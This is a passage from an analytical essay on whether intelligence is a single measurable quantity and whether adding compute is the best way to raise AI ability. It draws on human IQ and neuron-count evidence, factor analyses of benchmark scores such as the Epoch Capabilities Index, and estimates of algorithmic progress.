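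Iodine works differently. The body needs it to make thyroid hormones, which a growing brain requires. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* reports three earlier meta-analyses in which populations short of iodine scored between 8 and 13.5 points lower than populations with enough. Many of the underlying studies compared villages, which might have differed in other ways, such as wealth. But one of the meta-analyses included a separate analysis of eleven studies in which researchers gave people iodine, and the difference in scores was still about 8 points.

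The gain from iodine depends heavily on how much people already get, and somebody who gets enough has no reason to expect any benefit from more. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy*, an overview of meta-analyses, found that trials among women with mild or moderate deficiency were inconclusive about effects on their children's abilities. The effect may also be fairly narrow. *Diet and the Developing Brain* reports that iodine-deficient adolescents improved on nonverbal IQ in three out of four studies, but hardly at all on memory or attention.

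These are all ways of changing the same quantity, and their marginal gains have nothing to do with how well IQ tests measure it. Alexander's own examples support this point, since neither involved enlarging anyone's brain. He argues that intelligence explosions are not mystical because some have already happened. People became smart enough to invent writing, which let them leave "training data" for one another, and later to invent iodine supplements, which added a few IQ points across whole populations.

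A defender of scaling can reply that schools and books resemble additional training data, which also requires compute. They can also fairly object that the 6% figure, as a share of variance, depends on how much the input varies. Healthy adults' brains are fairly similar in size, whereas the compute behind AI models varies by factors of millions. An input that barely varies can't explain much of the variance, even if increasing it tenfold would greatly change the result. Both replies are good, and the human evidence doesn't show that scaling fails in AI. But both concern the effects of particular inputs, which still have to be argued once the measurement claim is settled.

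### The missing premises

Somebody who wants to get from the measurement claim to the scaling claim needs four more premises.

An argument from the first claim to the second would start with a common cause, a single capacity that makes a system better at mathematics, law and translation at once. There is no such capacity in the tutoring world. A common cause isn't strictly necessary, since compute might improve many separate skills at the same time, much as an athlete who trains every muscle gets stronger all over. But the argument still requires compute to improve a broad range of skills, and a ranking doesn't guarantee that it will. Whether benchmark scores show a common cause in AI systems is an empirical question.

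The second claim also requires that the cause of intelligence scores keep responding to compute beyond the range already tested, which past results don't guarantee. For example, a researcher who had studied only iodine-deficient villages might find that IQ rises steeply with iodine intake, extrapolate the trend, and wrongly predict that much higher intake would produce exceptionally high IQs.

Even if more compute keeps raising ability, it is the best way to do so only if it gives a better return than the alternatives. Suppose ability rises by 10 points whenever developers increase their compute tenfold, and also whenever a new idea makes the same compute ten times as effective. A research programme that would produce such an idea costs $500 million. A company that trains its models for $10 million would pay another $90 million for ten times the compute, so it should buy compute. A company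 that already spends $1 billion on training would pay another $9 billion, so it should fund the research. Both companies have the same measure of ability and the same relation between compute and ability, so the difference in their best investments comes entirely from prices and how much they already spend.

The fourth premise is that all this takes few domain-specific ideas. Compute might be the best thing to buy and still be useless unless experts prepare material for every skill, as with the practice environments that Patel describes. In that case scaling would work, but a large part of the Bitter Lesson would not apply.

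Establishing all four premises would nearly prove the scaling claim by itself. The measurement claim adds little beyond a meaning for the word "ability". Alexander's theory lists three inputs (size, arrangement and training data) without ranking them, so someone could accept it entirely and still not know which one to spend money on.

### Scaling without a general quantity

The second claim does not entail the first either. Searching more positions made Deep Blue better at chess, but no amount of searching would have taught it to read. Computation made AlphaGo stronger at Go and nothing else. Its successor AlphaZero used one general learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only its own.

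We can extend this to a world that contains only specialists, with ten programs that each score 100 on a different one of ten tests and 0 on the other nine. Any two tests then correlate at −0.11, because a program that does well on one does badly on the other. There is no positive manifold and no sensible answer to which program is the most intelligent, so "intelligence" is a useless word there. Yet the Bitter Lesson could still be true of each program, because the best way to improve it could be to give a general method more compute, and hiring experts in its field could be a waste of money.

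The scaling claim can be stated without assuming that intelligence is something that can increase. The usual wording, which is about increasing *intelligence*, does require that assumption if taken literally. But an engineer can make the same claim about skill at chess, then about skill at translation, and so on, and lose nothing that matters for deciding what to build. Sutton argues this way. *The Bitter Lesson* discusses which methods are effective, one field at a time, and the word "intelligence" appears in it only as part of the abbreviation "AI".

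### Support short of proof

Two claims can be logically independent and still be evidence for each other. If many abilities rise and fall together across AI systems, a shared cause becomes more likely, and compute is an obvious candidate. How much more likely depends on how well other explanations predict the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that compute is such a cause at 50%. They think there is a 90% chance that abilities correlate if it is, and a 50% chance if it isn't, since developers might be improving everything at once. If they then find that abilities do correlate, they should raise their estimate from 50% to 64%. That is some support, but not enough to justify a large investment in compute.

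The second claim may support the first more strongly than the reverse. If compute improves nearly everything, and developers believe this and act on it, their models will differ mainly in how much compute went into them. Such models are easy to rank, so the success of scaling would make it more reasonable to talk about intelligence as a quantity, at least for those models.

Comparing animal species tests the same idea without depending on what AI companies choose to build. If Alexander is right that the ranking of species mostly follows their neuron counts, one general input explains most of that ranking. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarised Herculano-Houzel's earlier work as suggesting that human abilities might simply reflect having the largest total number of neurons.

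Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability goes with the total number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Elephants are a difficulty for this proposal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the brain of one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion. By that count, the elephant should be far ahead of us in cognitive ability. But 97.5% of its neurons were in the cerebellum. Its cortex, although twice as heavy as ours, contained only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with our 16.3 billion. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took this as support for a narrower hypothesis, that cognitive ability goes with the number of neurons in the cortex.

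Changing the hypothesis after seeing the elephant data is a little suspect, but there is some independent reason for it. In other mammals the cerebellum has on average about four neurons for every one in the cortex, while in the elephant it has 45. The paper suggests that the extra neurons might control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. If so, many of the elephant's neurons would be specialised for those tasks, and nobody would expect them to help with reasoning, just as Deep Blue's chips were no help with reading.

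Cortical neuron counts do explain some things that brain size doesn't. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that a giraffe and a gorilla have cortices of about the same weight, around 400 grams, but the gorilla's has an estimated 8.9 billion neurons and the giraffe's 1.7 billion. The giraffe's count matches that of a rhesus monkey with a 70-gram cortex. The researchers acknowledge that they are speculating when they infer large differences in ability. Such speculation is a general weakness of the field, where counting neurons is now much easier than testing animals fairly. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls one of the main datasets on primates' abilities neither accurate nor comprehensive. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects the idea that any species is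 uniformly "more intelligent" than the others.

Neuron counts are also hard to match to intelligence among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of human cortical neurons, whose averages ran from 10.2 to 21 billion. In one of them, individuals ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. The person with the fewest neurons was closer in number to the elephant, which has 5.6 billion, than to the person with the most, but was presumably closer in intelligence to the other person. Different counting methods may explain part of the variation, but Pietschnig and colleagues think that neuron numbers are unlikely to explain why some people are more intelligent than others. So an input that accounts for differences in intelligence between species may account for little of the difference within one, and we could not infer from either comparison what a particular AI company should buy.

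Neuron counts therefore support the scaling claim somewhat, though less than Alexander's summary suggests. They are evidence that more of a general-purpose component can raise many abilities together if it is in the right place. They don't show that adding more is the best use of resources. We have no such comparison from evolution, and a larger brain also needs more food and a longer childhood.

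### Four positions

Neither claim entails the other, so one can coherently accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Alexander, writing in 2023, accepts both. But he never compares compute with new learning algorithms, so it is safer to attribute Sutton's version of the scaling claim to him than the strongest version.

People can accept the measurement claim and reject the scaling claim if they think that some systems really are more intelligent than others but that the next big improvement will come from an idea rather than more compute. McCarthy came close to this in 2007, when he wrote of degrees of intelligence but thought that computers had long been fast enough. Chollet's 2019 definition doesn't show that he holds this position now. It treats intelligence as a matter of degree and gives little credit for skill that developers buy, but it doesn't imply anything about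 which investment will make systems learn more efficiently, and that investment might turn out to be compute.

It is equally coherent to reject the measurement claim and accept the scaling claim, as the engineer in the world of specialists does. Barak partly takes this position in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*. He doubts that a single scale could cover even humans and elephants (elephants have impressive memories), but he ranks language models of one design by their compute, so he doesn't fit neatly into any of the four positions.

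The last option is to reject both claims and hold that there are only separate skills, each of which takes its own patient work. Alexander attributes something like this to the experts of the 2000s and 2010s, but an opponent's description is a poor basis for assigning the view to anyone. Brooks and LeCun have both criticised the enthusiasm for scaling, which doesn't show that either rejects both claims. Brooks's 2019 reply to Sutton was about where the human ingenuity goes. LeCun's more recent objection is that scaling up language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. A person could agree with LeCun and still think that intelligence comes in amounts, or that some other general method should get as much compute as possible.

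## What AI benchmark scores show about a single cause

An AI model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at law and programming too. Researchers have measured this pattern in large collections of benchmark scores, and some suspect that a single ability explains most of it. But the models they compare differ widely in size, age and budget, and any of these differences could make the scores rise together.

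### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few benchmarks can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the older model would fail nearly every question on a recent test and the newer one would get nearly everything right on an old test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing models and tests on a single scale. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks and works out which are harder by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of them. A model gets a higher ECI if it does better on harder benchmarks.

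Exam boards use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, both in the same units, and the expected score depends on the gap between them through a logistic (S-shaped) curve. A common version, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, borrows from the theory of exams, is

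score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the score from random guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. When c is 0, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.2 and no guessing, and that X has a difficulty of 120. An old model scored 27% on X, which puts its ability at 115. A middle model scored 88% on X, so its ability is 130, and 12% on Y, so Y has a difficulty of 140. A new model scored 73% on Y, so its ability is 145. The old and new models have no benchmark in common, but the curve predicts that the new one would score 99% on X and that the old one would score less than 1% on Y.

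A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. Epoch also has to choose the scale's zero and unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On any one benchmark, ten extra points always multiply the odds of success by the same amount, as with Elo ratings.

The program would produce an ECI for every model even if the benchmarks were unrelated, but it would then predict a model's separate scores badly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predictions match the actual scores very well. This is good evidence for the measurement claim, at least among current AI models.

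### How closely the benchmarks agree

Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, chosen so that every pair shared at least five models. The median rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models, was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. One passage of Epoch's analysis swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake, since it would be odd for a maths test to correlate better with coding tests than with other maths tests. The gap is small either way, so a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as another maths test would.

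Epoch used principal component analysis to look for patterns beyond the general one. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch estimated missing scores from the five most similar cases. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were positive on every benchmark and fairly even. The largest weights ranged from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark.

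Tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long task by itself had positive weights on the second component, while tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic has trained with a strong emphasis on programming and other long tasks. The five lowest all came from OpenAI, and they included both GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component therefore describes which kinds of task a model is relatively good at, not how good it is overall. It was also barely larger than the second component of a table of random numbers with the same shape, so it may not be stable.

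Kearns describes a 2023 factor study in which Burnell and colleagues tested 29 AI models on 34 tasks. They found an average correlation of 0.56 and settled on three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 open models, leaving 591. They tried grouping the tests into categories that psychologists use for people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but these didn't fit the scores. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They preferred the term "general achievement" because, according to Krakauer, they found little sign of fluid intelligence.

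In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark depended heavily on this factor.

These percentages depend on the choice of models and tests as well as on how general the models' abilities are. If 17 benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first component would be about 75%, yet Epoch's own component analysis, which used a different selection of benchmarks and models, found only half. A higher share for AI models than the 40–60% typical of human tests doesn't show that the models are more general than people. If psychologists gave one set of tests to toddlers, teenagers and professors together, they would find a very large general factor, because age and schooling would raise every score.

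### Model size as an explanation

The models in these studies vary even more than that mixed class. The largest in Burnell's sample had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest. Epoch gives a similar warning about release dates. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Differences in model size alone could produce a large first component. Suppose that each score is the sum of a size effect, which is the same on every test, and an independent effect specific to that test. If the size effect has a variance of 3 and the test-specific effect a variance of 1, any two tests share three of their four units of variance and correlate at 0.75. The first component of ten such tests would explain 77.5% of the variance, slightly more than Haznitrama and colleagues found. But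 among models of equal size, the tests would not correlate at all.

Kearns tried to separate size from ability using data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models with under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. The data included the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. The correlations between subtasks averaged 0.64 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

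In an ordinary factor model, hidden capabilities produce the scores, apart from some error. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has an earlier step, in which a model's size partly determines its capabilities. Written out for each of five capabilities k, the two steps are

capability_k = w_k × ln(n) + r_k

adjusted score = L_1 × capability_1 + … + L_5 × capability_5 + error

Here n is the number of parameters, w_k is how strongly size raises capability k, and r_k is the part of that capability that size doesn't explain. Each L is how much a subtask depends on one capability. The adjustment to the scores undoes the S-shape of the logistic curve, because going from 90% to 95% can take as much extra ability as going from 50% to 70%.

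Kearns had expected the ordinary factor model to find one dominant factor, which would turn out to be a stand-in for size once size had its own place. The first part of this came true, and the large factor did disappear in the final model:

| Treatment of the scores | Is size modelled separately? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 72% and 16% |
| Logistic | no | 41%, 37% and 14% |
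| Logistic | yes | 41%, 36% and 14% |

The shares are of communal variance, the variance that the factors jointly explain. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for scale, but the last two rows are nearly identical. The dominant factor split into several factors when Kearns adjusted the scores for the logistic curve, and adding size then changed almost nothing. The resulting factors may still be related, since the statistical model allows them to correlate and all three large ones rise with size.

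In a simpler and more informative calculation from the same work, Kearns fitted a curve predicting each subtask score from model size, subtracted the predictions, and correlated what was left. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue, which has a maximum of 19 for 19 subtasks, fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Controlling for size therefore removed about a fifth of the general component.

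Kearns also hid one subtask at a time and predicted the highest fifth of its scores from the models' other results. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured model and 1.47 with principal components, a difference that could easily be chance. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.56, which suggests that the benchmarks have something in common besides the effect of size.

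However, parameter count is only part of scale. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than training the much larger Chinchilla did. Two models of the same size can therefore differ greatly in training compute, so some of the correlation that remained after Kearns's correction may come from scale.

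A larger analysis of the same leaderboard supports a close link between size and the general factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. It compares six factor structures and favours one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, even after adjusting for who had submitted a model and how it had been tuned. Of the six specific factors, only the one for a test of broad knowledge rose much. At least among these models, then, size seems to raise mainly what the benchmarks have in common.

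Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified or merged copies of a few original models, so thousands of entries provide far fewer independent cases. This weakness also affects Kearns's study. The leaderboard also closed in March 2025 and includes only open models, which excludes most of the strongest systems.

The measurement claim doesn't depend on what causes the general factor, so it would hold even if scale were the entire cause. The scaling claim might even be stronger in that case, since one input would be raising many abilities at once. But there would be less reason to believe in a further hidden ability that two models with the same compute could have in different amounts. None of these studies can establish that scale is the cause, because developers who can afford large models can usually also afford better data and more researchers.

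### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer made a similar correction for release date. His collection covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but more than half the scores are missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Among these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Scores rose by 9 to 34 percentage points a year, depending on the benchmark. To remove this trend, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. The general improvement of models over time therefore explains part of the pattern, but apparently not most of it.

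His more striking result concerns change over time. Using four benchmarks, of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, he analysed four periods separately:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
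| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as a rise and fall. At the peak, all the companies were training larger versions of much the same design on more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Companies then began to specialise, and some built models that reason at length before answering. A second component in the last period seemed to separate skill at difficult reasoning from breadth of knowledge.

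This explanation is plausible, but the samples are tiny. A correlation of 0.90 from eight models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.98. For a correlation of 0.73 from seven models, the interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.96. For 0.43 from four models, it runs from about −0.91 to 0.98, which covers almost every possible correlation. Averaging several correlations helps somewhat, but less than one might expect, because they all come from the same few models.

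The 64% for the last period comes from only four models, so it is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. To check his other results, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark at random, which removes any real connection between the benchmarks, and recalculated the components thousands of times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure far more often. Krakauer says that four models are too few for the test and that more data are needed to judge the second component. In every analysis large enough to test, the first component was significant and the second was not.

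He is more confident about the earlier decline. With a fifth benchmark added and seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92% to 77%, which he calls a real divergence between models. The tests show a general factor in both periods, but they don't show that it shrank. By 2024 the best models were also close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks. When most models score between 90% and 95%, chance affects their ranking more, so correlations can fall even if the models are as general as before.

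Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative once he removed the general component. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The general component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. If a model is above its expected level on one benchmark, it must be below it on others. Five equally variable remainders that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

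The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which still correlated at 0.59 after he removed the general component, and school arithmetic and programming, which correlated at 0.53. Each pair seems to have something in common beyond that component, but 19 models are too few to show that the grouping will last.

### The deep world and the contingent world

The general factor still appears after every correction so far, though it is weaker. Two very different explanations for it remain, which Epoch's post calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay to develop all of them because customers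 want models that can do many things.

Scores look much the same in both worlds. If we replace the size effect in the earlier calculation with a developer's budget, spread evenly over subjects such as mathematics, law and programming, the benchmarks still correlate at 0.75. The first principal component of ten benchmarks still explains 77.5% of the variance, although no ability has helped any other. The tutoring world of the previous section was an extreme case of this.

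AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world better, because they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another without being trained specifically for them.

Epoch AI counts the component that separates Claude from other models as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks but made no similar effort in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics, although a deep ability should have carried over to it. I think even "slight" overstates the evidence, because the component is close to noise and a mostly deep world could also contain some specialisation. Epoch AI suggests that heavy spending on practice material for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since companies have less reason to buy it if general ability brings every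 skill with it. But they might also buy it because practice in one field improves performance in others, or because customers in that field won't wait.

Neither extreme fits all the evidence. Hardy and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning (extra training on examples of following instructions) were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, but 0.22 units lower on the general factor and about one unit lower on the factor for a test of reasoning about long stories. If a single cause determined every ability, developers couldn't raise one without raising the others. However, the comparison is observational, and part of the difference may come from how the tuned models format their answers.

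Families of models are hard to explain if benchmark scores rise together only because developers improve each ability separately. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, which share a design and most of their training text. The larger version is better across a broad range of subjects, although developers didn't have to improve it separately in each one. They did have to supply text about all those subjects, but additional compute then raised performance on many of them together.

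If our world is mostly contingent, general progress can still continue. According to Epoch's post, there is no obvious limit in principle to covering ever more tasks in training. But training a model on one skill would do little to improve its others, and improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for". Capabilities would keep rising broadly only as long as revenue and investment funded the work.

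### Experiments that could separate them

One approach is to compare models with the same training compute. If their abilities no longer correlate, differences in compute were producing the general factor. Kearns's correction is similar but uses parameters instead of compute, and it left an average correlation of 0.48. The remaining correlation doesn't favour the deep world, though, because a richer developer with the same number of chips could have bought better data in every subject. A proper test would also have to match models on data spending and training methods, most simply by having one developer train them all.

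Narrow training is a more direct test. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model and gives one of them extra training in mathematics only. If its maths score rises by 20 points and its scores in law and translation rise by 15, most of the gain has carried over, as in the deep world. If the other scores rise by one point, the training has improved mathematics and little else. The second copy should get the same amount of extra training on a neutral mixture of text, since otherwise the gain might come from the added compute rather than the mathematics.

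The result on instruction tuning comes from an imperfect version of this experiment. It suggests that one common kind of extra training changes particular abilities rather than improving every ability. But instruction following may be a poor choice of subject, because teaching a model to answer in exactly three paragraphs seems less likely to improve its reasoning than teaching it to prove theorems.

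Epoch's post proposes testing models on a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into the training data. In the deep world, generally strong models should still do well on it. In the contingent world, they should have no particular advantage, because no company has invested in that skill. In practice, outsiders don't know what a company's training data contains, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for its models. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are a biased selection.

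Haznitrama and colleagues ran something like this test with three tasks that psychologists designed for people. The first was Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a 3 × 3 grid. In the second, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one. The third was a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Ten models took versions of these tasks in text and in images. Their average results correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks.

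We would expect this in the deep world, and the correlation is probably above 0.5 even with only ten models. But some models may have been better prepared than others. All three tasks are well known in psychology, so the models' training text probably described them. The team generated new puzzles for the text version of Raven's matrices so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, but they could still have practised similar problems.

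The image version of the matrices gave a very different result, correlating at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, among the six models that had taken both. But the 0.09 comes from ten models and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so these results are weak evidence for a separate ability that general progress doesn't raise.

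The models may also have had trouble seeing the images. In the hard versions of the box search, several models fell to nearly zero when they had only images, even with a full history of their moves. In one case, adding a text description that contained only information already in the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. On the matrices, people did better with images, getting about 81% correct, compared with only 43–44% on the text puzzles. A generally capable model with poor vision would fail the image test whether or not benchmark scores have a single cause, so the test's low correlation doesn't help settle that question. A better test would use new text tasks and several dozen models from different developers.

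## Compute compared with other ways of raising ability

Whether compute is the best way to raise ability depends on what the buyer wants and by when. Suppose a company has three options, with invented figures for each. Expert-written practice tasks cost $10 million and add 2 points to its model's score this year. Chips cost $100 million and add 10 points this year. A research project costs $20 million and adds 8 points, but only after four years. The research adds the most points per dollar, and the chips add the most points this year. The company can't tell from either comparison which approach will have raised ability the most after thirty years, when chips may be thousands of times cheaper and the practice tasks will still add 2 points.

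Sutton's claim is about what works over decades. He grants that built-in knowledge helps at first, so a company's success with it this year doesn't refute him. Much of the criticism of scaling concerns the next dollar spent or the next year, and it can be right even if he is too. But advising a company to buy more chips now also involves a claim about the next dollar, and seventy years of history can't establish that claim.

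### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers compare new ideas with new chips by measuring how much compute the ideas save. If a method from 2025 needs 10²² operations to do what a method from 2023 did with 10²³, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Multiplying a company's actual compute by this gain gives its "effective compute", so a company with twice the chips and three times the efficiency has six times the effective compute. "Algorithmic" is a loose term because the measured gain usually includes the effect of better training data.

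Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann's team and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of improvement estimated by fitting the recorded losses. The two rates add, so if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The paper's overall estimate was also 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly three each year.

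Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with the kind of combined benchmark score that the ECI uses, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. (This b is not the one in the formulas above.) To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b was rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times. Using Llama 2 alone would have made it four times, and using Llama 3.1 alone twenty. If compute seems to buy less, the calculation has more improvement left over to credit to algorithms. With statistical error added, the range ran from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

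The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the least training compute that any model had needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across scores, and by a factor of 16 at the median.

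These figures describe followers catching up with a leader, which is easier than leading. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often train on the leader's answers. The leader may also have used more compute than it needed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model to reach one of the score bands, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet joined it about a week later, apparently with far less compute. The full version of the post acknowledges that algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Estimates from the bands ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000. A reader objected that a couple of models with unusually high compute were driving the result, but withdrew the objection after a rerun without Grok 3 and the largest Llama gave 44 and 16 instead of 60 and 16. The post's final guess for catch-up is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the truth is between 2 and 200.

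So the estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure measures progress in predicting text up to 2023. The later figures measure progress on benchmarks, and they include some gains from reinforcement learning and from developers targeting those benchmarks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree much more closely, at 3 to 4 times a year. But one is based on text prediction, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one is based on the falling price of answers, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

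*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) also points out a statistical problem. Companies decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the ones with the best methods also train on the most text, a formula that doesn't account for differences in methods will attribute the effects of both to the text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho responds to this criticism of his 2024 paper by accepting that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated. He now guesses that the gain is about 10 times a year once all kinds of training are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but says this guess could change from day to day.

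### Dividing the credit

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about five times a year. Because compute and efficiency multiply, the natural way to divide the growth between them is on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows g times a year, the share due to compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g)

With g = 3 this is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. With g = 6 it is 47%. Over the whole range from 1 to 50, compute's share runs from 100% down to 29%, so the calculation can't tell us whether chips or ideas contributed more. (Putting in MIRI's 16 or 60 would be a mistake, since those figures aren't about progress at the frontier.)

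In a similar calculation in 2024, Ho and colleagues found that algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000 over nine years and compute a factor of about a million. They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the causes in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. With this method, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in text prediction to scaling.

The fivefold annual growth describes the largest models, which aren't always the best. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 55% a year. Replacing 5 with 1.55 lowers compute's share to at most 29% with g = 3 and at most 20% with g = 6. For the models considered best in those years, better methods and data probably mattered more than bigger training runs.

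### Ideas that need compute

All these calculations assume that an idea saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that an old design's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−0.08) and a new design's to C^(−0.10), where C is the compute, and that the two designs are equally good when C is 1. To match the new design at any larger C, the old one needs C^1.25. The new design therefore saves a factor of C^0.25, which is 10 when C is ten thousand and 100 when C is a hundred million. Someone measuring efficiency as companies scaled up to that level would record a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, even though there had been only one new idea, at the start. The gain needed both the idea and the compute, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

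Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that something like this may have happened. They first removed small improvements that developers have made to transformers since 2017 from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Going from the older design to a modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for things they didn't test, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far below 22,000.

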